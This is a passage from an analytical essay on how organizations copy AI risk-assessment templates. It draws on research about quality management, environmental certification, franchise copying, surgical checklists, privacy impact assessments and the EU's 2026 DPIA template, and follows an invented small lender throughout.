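DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures work through other organizations, common authorities or shared professions. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a route to similar documents that needs none of these. A language model proposes wordings, people select some of them, and some of the selected wordings stay in circulation. When many writers use the same few models, they choose from the same range of suggestions. If their standards are also similar, their choices push the field's language in one direction.

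In this account, institutions have a large effect when they write a wording into a template or style guide, because the wording then persists. An AI-drafted sentence in an email may be read only once, but if it is in a risk template, every later user reads it.

Suppose two unconnected lenders in different countries each ask a chatbot who a loan-scoring tool might harm. Their lists will probably overlap a great deal, although neither copied the other. If the chatbot leaves out seasonal workers, both lenders may miss them.

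The paper is conceptual, and the studies it draws on concern other kinds of writing. One estimated that language models had helped write as much as 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. In another, readers rated stories written with an AI model's ideas as more creative, but those stories were more similar to each other. A similar effect is reasonable to expect in risk assessments, which are more formulaic than stories, but these studies do not show how large it would be.

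The effect should also depend on what the user tells the model. An officer who describes the district, its farms and its lack of other lenders might get a warning about seasonal income that the vendor's form would never have given. Language models could make assessments more alike when users give little context and more specific when they give a lot. Liapis and Panagopoulos also say that researchers need to compare documents with what people would have written without AI. This comparison matters because two honest assessments of the same credit tool will share many sentences for good reasons.

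### The case for copying

Copying is often a sensible way to learn, though the theory can make it sound foolish. An issuer that has examined many systems knows things the small lender could not discover alone. Firms also copy for mixed motives. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study in which early and late adopters alike wanted both real improvements and legitimacy, contrary to an older claim that early adopters want improvements and late adopters want legitimacy.

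Learning by copying works only if the issuer's situation resembles the adopter's and someone has seen results. If 30 lenders use a form but 28 chose it because the first two did, its popularity reflects only two independent judgements, and those two lenders may never have checked whether the form found anything.

Another reply is that organizations use the same form in different ways. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) criticize earlier research for concentrating on how fast practices spread and neglecting how they vary. In their model, adaptation depends on both the practice and the adopter. But an adopter's changes may be improvements or evasions, and readers cannot tell which from the form alone. *Striving for Responsible AI* (Thuis and Levina, 2025), a three-year study of a European telecommunications company, found that staff often did not use the company's AI development platform as intended,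 even though managers saw it as a key part of governing AI.

Legitimacy has practical value too. A recognized form can reassure a buyer, and in Texas it may help a company claim legal protection. It can also make it easier for a junior employee to raise an awkward question, because an official form requires an answer. Meyer and Rowan thought that a show of good faith might be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best. But the adopter gets most of the benefit, while a missed risk harms the seasonal workers, so a form can be worthwhile for the lender without protecting them.

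### Predictions that evidence could refute

Boxenbaum and Jonsson want researchers to make the theory of isomorphism falsifiable. The arguments above lead to six predictions about borrowed AI templates.

- **Late adopters customize less.** Organizations that take up a form once it has become normal have less reason to care how well it works. The prediction fails if late adopters change severity thresholds, named offices and lists of affected groups as often as early adopters do. Later versions of a form may need fewer changes, so a fair test would compare adopters of the same version.
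- **Organizations complete the forms, but their decisions stay the same.** After a form becomes compulsory, the number of finished assessments should jump while organizations alter, delay or drop AI systems about as often as before. A clear rise in such decisions would count against the prediction, unless something else, such as a scandal, explains it.
- **Gaps in the issuer's form reappear in adopters' assessments.** Organizations that use Microsoft's 2022 form should discuss appeals less often than those whose form has a question about complaints. If they discuss appeals just as often, adopters are filling the gap themselves. Careful adopters may also miss what no question raises, so this prediction concerns detection and says little about motive.
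- **Documents grow alike faster than practices do.** Organizations that share a form should produce similar paperwork but differ in who reviews a system and how closely. Equally similar reviews would refute this.
- **Adopters keep forms that find nothing.** An organization that copied in order to learn should rewrite or abandon a form after several assessments that brought out no new risk. One that copied for legitimacy has little reason to. Frequent rewriting for this reason would favour the learning explanation.
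- **Users of the same language model write more alike, even when they start from different templates.** If the similarity disappears once researchers allow for the template and the type of AI system, shared models are adding little.

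## Statistical studies of earlier borrowed practices

AI risk templates are too new for anyone to have followed hundreds of adopters over a decade. Researchers have done this for older practices that spread in a similar way, including quality programmes, environmental certificates, franchise manuals and surgical checklists. They measured outcomes such as costs, pollution, shop openings and deaths, which are easier to count than unnoticed risks. The results therefore apply to AI templates only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some practices than for others.

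### Early and late adopters of quality management

The best-known support for the prediction that late adopters customize less comes from research on total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for reducing errors and improving an organization's work. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, combined a survey with archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters customized TQM to become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the version that had become normal.

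According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Customization or conformity?*, the team expected hospitals that followed the usual pattern more closely to gain legitimacy and lose efficiency. They also expected that having many partner hospitals already using TQM would make an early adopter's programme less standard but a late adopter's more standard. The data strongly supported these predictions. A plausible explanation is that early adopters asked their partners how to make the methods work, while later ones asked what a proper programme looked like.

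AI templates also spread through networks. The agencies that founded the GovAI Coalition could discuss drafts that nobody yet regarded as standard. An agency that joins in 2027 may find a finished fact sheet and assume that it should use the sheet unchanged.

The hospitals chose when to adopt TQM, which makes the cause hard to establish. Late adopters may have had less money or fewer skilled staff, which could explain both why they did not customize TQM and why they gained less. The finding also does not mean that late adopters would have done better without it.

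Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, also studied TQM in American hospitals but argue that money and standing motivate early and late adopters alike. Early adopters hope to gain them, while late adopters fear losing them. If they are right, when a lender adopted a form is weak evidence about whether it cares who the tool harms. A late adopter may care a great deal but adopt the form only to avoid trouble, and so could still do the minimum.

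The EU's compulsory questionnaire will make almost every deployer a late adopter, and none will be free to rewrite the questions. They can still tailor their answers, choose whom to consult and decide what to do about a risk. Hospitals that adopted standard TQM had similar freedom in daily work, so measuring how closely a programme matches the standard version may miss some of the most useful adaptation.

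### Certificates with and without implementation

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for procedures but sets no limits on pollution, so two factories with the same certificate can have very different emissions.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities and found no significant difference overall. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not.

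An average can easily hide an effect like this. If 30 of 100 certified factories follow the standard carefully and cut their accidents by 20%, while the other 70 change nothing, the average cut is 6%, which a researcher could mistake for chance. A study comparing organizations with and without an AI template could likewise conclude that the template was useless, even though it had helped everyone who used it properly. A buyer has the opposite problem, because it cannot tell from the certificate which kind of factory it is dealing with.

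Dividing the factories by quality of implementation does not prove that careful implementation caused the better results, because well-run factories probably implement standards well and also pollute less for other reasons.

Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, examined how much implementation varied. Their 2005–2006 online survey of 3,196 American certificate holders received 421 replies (about 13%). Managers rated from 1 to 5 how far the standard had become part of daily operations. About 40% of facilities averaged 4 or more, and almost 11% reported little or no effort. The true share of weak implementers is probably higher, because the respondents were environmental managers with a reason to make their work look good, and managers with little to show may not have replied.

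The survey also covered performance management, which means setting clear goals, measuring progress and checking that the facility meets its goals. ISO 14001 leaves this to each organization. Managers rated how much their facility had improved since certification on up to ten subjects, such as waste, permit violations and emergency preparedness. Yin and Schmeidler counted only the subjects the facility had chosen as goals.

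The model controlled for size, industry, years since certification and other certificates. Each extra point for integration into daily work was associated with about 0.2 points more improvement on the five-point scale, and each extra point for performance management with about 0.3. A factory that scored 5 for integration would therefore report about 0.6 points more improvement than a similar factory that scored 2. That is a substantial gap, roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation across facilities. But the model explained only about a fifth of the variation in improvement.

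The main weakness is that the same manager rated both the effort and the results, and an enthusiast may score both too highly. Yin and Schmeidler ran a statistical check for this bias and found no sign of it. They had also hoped to use federal data on toxic releases, which would have been much better evidence, but most respondents did not supply the identification number needed to match the records.

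For an AI template, integration would mean doing the assessment while the organization can still change its plans. Performance management would mean checking later whether the form's answers were right. The small lender in the invented example could check its answers with little effort by recording each winter how many seasonal workers it refused, how many appealed and how many appeals succeeded. The vendor's form does not require this, just as ISO 14001 did not require factories to set performance goals.

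Whether a borrowed procedure works better than a home-made one is a separate question. Yin and Schmeidler review several earlier studies that found certification added little to a facility's existing environmental management system, and two that found it helped. In their own survey, 60% of facilities had no such system before they prepared for certification, or had set one up less than a year earlier. Managers at these facilities credited certification with more of their improvement than other managers did, possibly because they had nothing else to credit, but they did not report more improvement.

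### The average effect of conforming

The hospital and factory studies each examine one practice. *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009) is a meta-analysis of earlier research that tests whether conforming to institutional norms helps or hurts organizations in general. It found that organizations that adopt the standard template improve both their symbolic performance (how others regard them) and their substantive performance (their actual results). "Template" here means any accepted way of organizing, so the finding is not specifically about question lists.

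This result and the evidence that hospitals lost efficiency by conforming can both be true, because a hospital with standard TQM may do better than one with no quality programme but worse than one that customized its programme. Which comparison matters depends on the adopter's real alternatives. A national bank could write its own AI risk form or adapt another organization's. A lender with two loan officers will probably use the vendor's form or none, so the average result is encouraging for an organization like that.

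Heugens and Lander also found that social structure only weakly influences what organizations do, and that the pressure to conform is stronger in some fields than in others. Managers therefore seem to have more freedom than the image of an iron cage suggests. The good average result is less reassuring for people outside the organization, because studies in this literature usually measure substantive performance by the organization's own results.

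### When exact copying works

Most advice on borrowed templates assumes that customization is good. Research on franchises provides the best argument against customizing early.

Szulanski and Jensen (2006), in *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, studied a franchise company's transfer of its methods to other countries. Growth stalled where the local operator changed the methods early, and the network grew remarkably fast where the operator stayed close to the original. Szulanski and Jensen explain this by the original's value in diagnosing problems. When something goes wrong, an operator who has copied a working example exactly can look for differences from it, but one who has already changed many things cannot tell whether the problem lies in the method, the changes or the country.

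Szulanski and Jensen (2008), in *Growing through copying*, followed this up with data on transfers by Mail Boxes Etc. to 23 countries. BYU's news release about the research, *When innovation hurts*, describes the method. The company sold each master licensee the right to build a network in one country, along with a 52-week plan of 335 steps. The researchers compared how many steps each licensee followed with how many shops opened.

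Licensees who followed 33 more steps, about a tenth of the plan, had 20 more shops after eight years. A licensee who followed the whole plan would have had 163 more shops than the average licensee, who followed about half of it. If each additional tenth added 20 shops, the gain would be only 100, so the estimated benefit rises steeply towards full compliance. The 163 figure may depend heavily on the statistical model if few licensees came close to following every step.

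The Austrian licensee thought the market was too unlike the United States and recruited more educated franchisees who could innovate. These franchisees wanted higher returns than the business produced, the pool of candidates shrank, and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee also doubted the American model but copied it exactly for four years before changing it, and built the company's second-largest network. After eight years the advantage of close copying disappeared, and adapting to the local market became more important.

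An earlier study, Jensen and Szulanski's *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, examined 122 transfers of good practice inside companies. It found that adapting a practice made transfer across borders significantly harder, although Jensen and Szulanski had expected adaptation to make it easier. Some of this association may arise because people are more likely to change a practice that is already proving difficult to transfer.

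Exact copying was valuable in the franchise case because the original network was visibly successful and nobody knew which of its 335 steps could safely be dropped. Licensees could also tell whether the plan was working by counting shops.

An organization that borrows an AI risk form usually does not know which questions matter, and it cannot treat the original as proven. Nobody outside Microsoft, for example, can see how many harms its form has prevented. The lender might delete a question about people who never use the system because it seems irrelevant, and then overlook the effects on an applicant's family. It is therefore sensible to keep the whole question list for the first few assessments and to record the reason for any later change.

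The franchise evidence does not support copying the vendor's answers, because even an operator who follows the franchise format exactly has to supply local details, such as the shop's address.

It also counts against the most common kind of borrowing. The Canadian licensee copied a whole procedure in order. By that standard, an organization that downloads Microsoft's form without the review procedure around it has drastically adapted the practice, even if it leaves the form's wording unchanged.

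Ansari and colleagues distinguish technical, cultural and political fit between a practice and its adopter, which helps to identify what must change. The vendor's severity scale is a technical misfit that can be solved by rewriting it. The misfit is political when no one has the authority to switch off the tool, and a new question about this will help only after the owner gives someone that authority.

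### Surgical checklists

Surgery is the closest comparison to a borrowed form, because researchers counted deaths before and after many hospitals adopted nearly the same document. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist that a surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that antibiotics have been given in time, and counts instruments and sponges.

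Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from about 56 deaths to 32, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no separate comparison group, and staff may have taken more care in general because they knew researchers were watching.

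A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Hospitals reported using it almost every time. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

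If the checklist had worked as well as in the eight hospitals, Ontario's death risk would have fallen to about 0.38%. The margin of error rules out an effect that large, but not a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that teams had not really used the checklist. Three months may also be too short for teams to change their habits.

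Later studies followed hospitals for longer. In South Carolina, hospitals could join a voluntary programme that helped them introduce the checklist. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme and rose slightly at 44 others. Hospitals that volunteer and finish are probably better managed, or at least keener to improve, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

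Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, studied the checklist's national introduction. Surgical deaths were hardly falling before hospitals introduced the checklist, fell quickly during its introduction and fell more slowly afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. However, Scotland was also running a wider patient safety programme at the time, and other surgical improvements may have contributed.

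*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports on a programme in Michigan intensive care units to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that staff place in large veins. The programme promoted five known precautions, including hand washing and removing tubes that patients no longer needed. Each unit had a doctor and a nurse to lead the work and received regular figures on its infections. The average infection rate fell by about 80% within 18 months.

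England repeated the programme under the name Matching Michigan. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) found that infections in adult units fell by more than half. But units that started later had already improved while they waited, and rates did not fall any faster after staff received the training. The improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections that had begun before the programme.

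| Place | How the practice arrived | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | Research project | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | Public reporting requirement | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina | Voluntary programme, 14 hospitals | Deaths | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina | 44 other hospitals | Deaths | 3.50% | 3.71% |
| Scotland | National programme | Deaths | 0.76% (2000) | 0.46% (2014) |
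| Michigan | Voluntary programme | Infections per 1,000 days of catheter use | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| England | National programme | Infections per 1,000 days of catheter use | 3.7 | 1.48 |

The rows are useful for comparing changes in death rates, but not the rates themselves, because the studies included different operations and patients.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, used observation and interviews in 19 English units to find out why the programme had made so little difference. English hospitals had already had years of government campaigns against infection, and many staff saw the programme as one more instruction from above. Some also distrusted the infection figures. Although the English programme copied the technical content faithfully, it could not reproduce the history of the Michigan units, which had joined a project that doctors and nurses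 regarded as their own.

These studies fit the distinction between adopting a practice and benefiting from it. Ontario reached nearly complete adoption on paper with little measurable benefit, while the places with larger benefits generally also gave teams practical help. Scotland's national programme succeeded, so compulsion or central direction is not necessarily the problem.

### Known steps and unknown risks

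Teams complete both surgical checklists and AI risk assessments before doing something that is hard to undo. Both can give a junior member a reason to speak up, and managers can count completed forms far more easily than harms avoided. The Ontario result is therefore a warning to regulators who plan to judge AI assessments by how many organizations submit them.

In a note on the checklist, the WHO encourages additions and changes to suit local practice, and the eight hospitals in the first study fitted it into their own routines. The successful trials therefore tested a common core with local adjustments, rather than the exact copying that worked for the franchise.

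The main difference is that most items on the surgical list remind people of steps already known to be right. An antibiotic dose shortly before the first cut helps prevent infection in both Seattle and New Delhi, so the issuer can print the correct answer with the question. Nobody who writes an AI risk form can do that for "Who might this system wrongly refuse?", because the answer depends on the adopter.

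Some items on an AI form, like those on the surgical list, check for known precautions, such as giving staff separate passwords, telling applicants that software assessed them and making sure someone can switch off the tool. The evidence from surgery is most relevant to these items. It suggests that a borrowed list can help if staff actually use it and have support.

The surgical checklist also includes a few open-ended questions. Before the first cut, the surgeon describes any critical or unusual steps, and the anaesthetist raises concerns about the particular patient. These questions come much closer to looking for context-specific risks. The studies measured the checklist as a whole, so they cannot show whether these conversations saved lives or whether the gains came from antibiotics and sponge counts.

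Hospitals also learn from their results much sooner than most users of AI risk forms. A surgical team knows within 30 days whether its patient survived, and a province can compare 100,000 operations. The lender gets almost no such feedback, so a useless question could stay on its form for years.

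## Research on privacy impact assessments

Privacy officers, like the small lender, seldom find out whether an assessment prevented any harm. But they have been filling in standard forms since the 1990s, often because the law requires it, and researchers have studied the results. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) resembles an AI risk assessment more closely than a surgical checklist does, because its most important questions are open ones, such as who could suffer harm.

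### Three decades of standard forms

New Zealand and Canada pioneered privacy impact assessments (PIAs) in the mid-1990s, and the US Congress made them compulsory for federal agencies in 2002. The European version is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required for high-risk uses of personal data since May 2018. According to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), organizations previously had to notify regulators of most uses of personal data. Now the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data, must assess the risks itself. Brazil and Virginia have since introduced similar duties.

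In a DPIA, the controller must describe the planned use of data, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out safeguards. The GDPR prescribes no format, so a controller can write its own form or borrow one from a regulator, a standards body or a supplier. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The authority then has eight weeks to advise, or fourteen in complex cases.

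A controller that skips a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Rating risks as low does not necessarily satisfy a regulator, either. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35.

If the small lender in the invented example were in the EU, it would almost certainly need a DPIA. European regulators have published nine criteria for high risk, and a use of data that meets two of them usually requires an assessment. The lender's tool meets two because it scores people and its result can keep them from getting a loan. The lender, as controller, would have to carry out the assessment, and the vendor would have to help if it only handles data on the lender's behalf.

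This history makes PIAs the best available precedent for AI templates. Thousands of organizations doing different work have had to answer much the same questions, under laws that give the answers some force. PIAs are an imperfect match because they start from personal data, and an AI system can do harm without using any. One that schedules irrigation, for example, could ruin a farmer's harvest.

### What 45 studies found

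*Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how organizations use PIAs in practice. The team searched four scientific databases in November 2023 and found 746 records. Two reviewers screened the records independently, and the team kept 45 studies. It excluded papers that only proposed a method or tried one on a hypothetical case.

The studies describe benefits and problems in about equal measure. The benefit they mention most often is help with obeying the law and dealing with regulators, followed by advice on good practice and then protecting people from privacy harms. That order fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organizations adopt procedures partly to look legitimate, but it reflects only how many studies mentioned each benefit, not how large the benefit was.

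Some benefits of privacy impact assessments (PIAs) are relevant to detecting privacy risks. A PIA makes a project team justify each item of data it collects and gives developers a systematic way to connect legal principles to the system they are building. Questions about the particular setting can help staff understand what a privacy risk would mean there. Teams that start early can also change a design while changes are still easy to make.

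The problems affect all four stages of transfer. Where no law requires a privacy impact assessment, organizations often do not do one, and the cost is hardest for start-ups and small companies to bear. When organizations do start one, the people in charge often know too little about how their organization handles data to complete the form properly.

Teams miss privacy risks in several ways. They write about risks to the organization, such as a fine, instead of risks to its customers, and they give little attention to their own employees. They overlook events outside normal operations, such as the police gaining access to the data. Some staff confuse privacy with security, so they consider hackers but not what the organization itself plans to do with the information.

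Even a good assessment may have no effect. Some organizations carry out a PIA after they have settled the design and spent the money. Clients reject recommendations, and nobody checks later whether staff took the promised measures. Some practitioners said that finished PIAs are filed away and ignored. Assessors also have a reason to be lenient, since the organization they assess usually pays them.

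Iwaya and colleagues warn in particular that a team using a checklist may tick off a system's properties without understanding the risks. Their examples are the British and French regulators' forms, which are among those that organizations borrow most readily. The British form is mentioned in 17 of the 45 studies in their review, and the French one in eight. They also say that people can misuse a thorough method if they lack knowledge of privacy or treat the assessment as a formality.

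Some organizations that devised their own process had no systematic method and could not meet the requirements of the GDPR. Iwaya and colleagues support this point by citing criticism of the official DPIA for Germany's Covid contact-tracing app. Small businesses can finish a short questionnaire more easily, but a regulator may not accept the result.

The reviewers consider one form of reuse good practice, in which an organization that has done many PIAs compiles a catalogue of common risks and remedies for later teams. Some regulators also publish such catalogues. A catalogue can alert the lender to the danger of a shared password, but it is much less likely to mention farm workers whose income stops every winter.

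### How strong the evidence is

Thirty of the 45 studies are original research. Twenty-eight of them used qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews, and only four used surveys (two studies did both). The remaining papers mostly recount their authors' own experience at companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone.

Iwaya and colleagues appraised the 28 qualitative studies with a standard checklist. They judged that most had a clear question and plausible conclusions, but that only 10 described their fieldwork in enough detail and only five had reliable procedures for analysing their data. Readers often cannot tell how many people the researchers interviewed or how they analysed the answers.

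The surveys are no stronger. Most used convenience samples, and none gave margins of error. The most representative survey went to the data protection authorities of the EU's 27 member states, and 17 replied. It recorded regulators' opinions of PIAs, which are useful for policy but do not show whether PIAs reduce harm.

Iwaya and colleagues conclude from a review of 45 studies that strong evidence of effectiveness is still lacking and that a single privacy impact assessment method is unlikely to suit everyone. They found no controlled trials. Eight of the studies applied an existing method, four of them using the French regulator's, and five described methods that organizations had made for themselves. The review reports no direct comparison between borrowed and home-made methods, although that is what an adopter most needs to know, and leaves the comparison of approaches to future research.

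Another systematic review, by Wairimu and colleagues, covered evaluations of the PIA methods that academics have proposed. It does little to fill the gap, because organizations seldom use those methods and borrow forms mainly from regulators.

Secrecy makes better research difficult because researchers see only a small and probably flattering sample of PIAs. Iwaya and colleagues, drawing on Wadhwa's *Privacy impact assessment reports: A report card*, say that governments often make their PIAs hard to find on websites or do not publish them, and that private companies publish almost none. Some organizations fear that staff would criticize a project less freely if outsiders could read their comments. Callaghan Innovation gave a similar reason for withholding the table of harms from its assessment of GovGPT.

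The research comes mostly from Europe and North America, and 27 of the 45 studies mention the GDPR. Findings about organizations that face large fines and have a data protection officer may not hold in countries without such fines or officers.

### One legal duty, two departments

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) shows most clearly why the same questions lead to different assessments. It compares how the US State Department and Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed similar technology under the same law. Both wanted to put radio tags, small chips that a machine can read without contact, into travel documents.

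The E-Government Act of 2002 required both departments to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before buying or developing such a system. In 2003, the White House's budget office told agencies what to include: the threats to privacy, the alternatives, the measures against each risk, the reasons for the final design, and any choices the agency had made because of the PIA. The two departments therefore worked from the same list of contents, but each wrote its own PIA.

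The State Department planned a passport with a radio chip that held the information on the photo page and a digital copy of the photograph. As early as January 2003, its officials had discussed "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge. The department's public privacy impact assessment (PIA) was seven paragraphs long and mentioned neither the radio technology nor its risks. The department did not order tests of the chip's weaknesses until February 2005, several months after completing the PIA.

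That same month the department argued in a proposed rule that the chip needed no encryption because it held only information already visible in the passport. The department overlooked that a stranger with the right equipment might read an unprotected chip by radio, even through a closed passport in a traveller's pocket, and learn that its owner is American. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that this alone could expose someone to violence.

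After public criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a code that locks the chip to unauthorized readers, and encryption. The launch slipped by a year. Officials knew about the risk before they wrote the PIA but did not include it in the assessment, and outsiders had to force the change.

The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to record when foreign visitors left the country by land. Under its US-VISIT programme, it proposed putting a radio tag in the form that visitors carry. The tag would contain only a number, which officials could match to a record in a secure database. The department's two PIAs described the system and its data flows and set out threats and countermeasures in charts. Its privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, and the department incorporated points from those meetings into later assessments and the design.

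| | State Department | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Passport | Entry and exit form for foreign visitors |
| Data on the chip | Passport details and photograph | An identifying number |
| Length of the public PIA | Under two pages | Two PIAs, of 8 and 33 pages |
| Treatment of risks | None | Threats and countermeasures in charts |
| Changes to the design | After public criticism of the proposed rule | During the assessment process |
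| Outcome | Launched a year late with more protection | Abandoned in 2007 |

DHS had less legal reason to be thorough, because the budget office's guidance let agencies decide whether to carry out a PIA when the information concerned foreigners. A legally binding template cannot explain why a department did more than the law required, so Bamberger and Mulligan looked for reasons inside the organizations.

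They credit three features of DHS:

- **An independent privacy officer of high rank.** Congress created the post in the law that set up the department. Its first holder, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the secretary and kept the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. At State, the responsible official was an assistant secretary who had privacy added to a wider job, and the post stood empty for more than a year after its holder became an ambassador.
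- **Expert staff close to the work.** Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and training specialists, many with earlier experience in privacy, and placed privacy officers inside the operating divisions. US-VISIT had its own.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Kelly persuaded the secretary to set up an advisory committee of privacy and security experts from business and universities. It met quarterly, chose its own agenda and questioned officials about their projects.

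The role of expert staff supports the earlier expectation that a template transfers better when trained people bring it. Several members of Kelly's office were active in professional associations, where they learned what their peers regarded as a good risk analysis. Bamberger and Mulligan connect this to DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. Here that pressure spread good practice as well as paperwork.

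The committee is a weaker explanation. In 2004, DHS published both of the US-VISIT assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan cite, but it did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee therefore cannot have shaped those two documents, though it may have improved what followed, including the decision to drop the tags.

It is also uncertain whether the PIAs led DHS to drop the tags. The secretary's stated reason was that the system could not do its job. Tests had shown reliability problems, and a tag in a paper form could not prove that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process and the scrutiny around it greatly helped reveal these problems. That is plausible, but reliability tests alone could have led to the same decision.

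### How far the comparison reaches

Two cases are not enough to distinguish between three explanations, especially when all three trace back to one energetic person. The systems also differed. The State Department was dealing with citizens' passports and an international standard, while DHS was building a new programme in a new department, with few established routines to hinder a privacy officer. Bamberger and Mulligan relied partly on an interview with Kelly about her own work, and one of them was seeking the State Department's test results through a freedom of information request. They call their analysis preliminary.

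Iwaya and colleagues appraised a later version, Bamberger and Mulligan's *PIA Requirements and Privacy Decision-Making in US Government Agencies* (2012). They judged its results credible and its conclusions justified, but marked it down for its choice of method and its description of the fieldwork.

Some evidence suggests that the difference went beyond one pair of projects. In Senate testimony, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2008), a campaign group, said that PIAs at DHS were 25 to 35 pages long, while most at the State Department were one or two. Length is a crude measure, since a long document can consist of standard text, but a one-page assessment of a complicated system can hardly discuss threats, alternatives and countermeasures.

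Ranked by the number of completed forms, the State Department looked far better than DHS, even though its PIAs were only one page long. For the 2006 financial year, it reported complete or current PIAs for 151% of the systems that needed one, an impossible figure caused by a difference in terminology. DHS admitted that it lacked a compliant PIA for 76% of its systems, which also shows that its good work on US-VISIT did not extend to most of them.

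The arrangement at DHS was fragile. Kelly left, the post was vacant for ten months, and her successor had little experience of privacy policy beyond legal notices and information requests. A new secretary moved authority over privacy policy to a central office, though the law and its list of required contents had not changed. An organization that borrows a form from a well-run department would get the list of contents, but it would still have to find someone like Kelly.

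Outside enforcement might make the results of privacy impact assessments (PIAs) depend less on one person. Congress modelled the PIA loosely on the environmental impact statement, which a 1969 law requires for major federal projects. Many agencies resisted at first. Then a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidelines, and courts stopped projects whose statements were inadequate. Agency staff credit that oversight with making environmental concerns a normal part of decisions. But by 2008 no one had challenged a PIA in court, and the White House had left privacy to a policy analyst with little authority.

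The comparison suggests that organizations using AI templates should think as carefully about who fills in a form as about its wording. Both departments worked from the same requirements, so the comparison does not show that wording is unimportant. The small lender cannot hire a privacy office, but it could ask an outside accountant or a farmers' association to question its answers, and the owner could agree in advance to reply in writing.

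### A template for the whole European Union

Until 2026, European controllers chose among many national DPIA forms. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a common one on 10 March 2026. It published the form on 14 April and took comments until 9 June. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has seven sections, numbered from 0 to 6:

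- 0: an overview, including the team, the scope and what the team left out
- 1: a systematic description of the data, purposes, context and technical means
- 2: the legal basis, the need for each item of data and the measures for compliance
- 3: necessity and proportionality
- 4: risk assessment and an action plan
- 5: the views of the data protection officer and of the people affected
- 6: the decision

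The split between sections 3 and 4 should help with context-specific risks. In section 3, the controller lists the harms that could arise when the system works as planned. Section 4 adds harms from accidents, attacks and malfunctions. At the small lender, the shared password belongs in section 4. The refusal of seasonal workers belongs in section 3, because the tool is doing what the vendor designed it to do. If the form covered only malfunctions, the lender could answer every question correctly without mentioning those workers.

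Other fields also require local facts. The controller has to describe the context, including any vulnerable groups, and explain how people can exercise their rights, such as the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. If it does not consult the people affected, it has to say why. In Section 6, the controller must choose to reject the project, consult the authority, approve the project, or approve it on conditions that it names.

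These features bring the form closer to the effect stage than Microsoft's 2022 template, which at minimum requires only a check at sign-off that the assessment is complete. The form alone doesn't show whether controllers will use the option to reject. For example, a lender that has already signed a three-year contract is likely to find reasons to approve.

In *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the EDPB says that controllers may rate risk by whichever method they prefer and need not use the template. Those that do use it must explain their scales for likelihood and severity, how they rank risks and what level of risk they accept.

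This freedom lets controllers fit the scale to their own circumstances, but it also means the same facts can lead to different duties. Suppose two lenders multiply likelihood by severity and call a risk high when the result exceeds half the maximum. Both consider wrongly refusing a seasonal worker a loan serious and moderately likely. The first uses three levels and scores the risk 2 × 3 = 6 out of 9, or 67%. The second uses five levels and scores it 3 × 4 = 12 out of 25, or 48%. Only the first lender rates the risk high, so only that lender must consult the authority if it can't reduce the risk.

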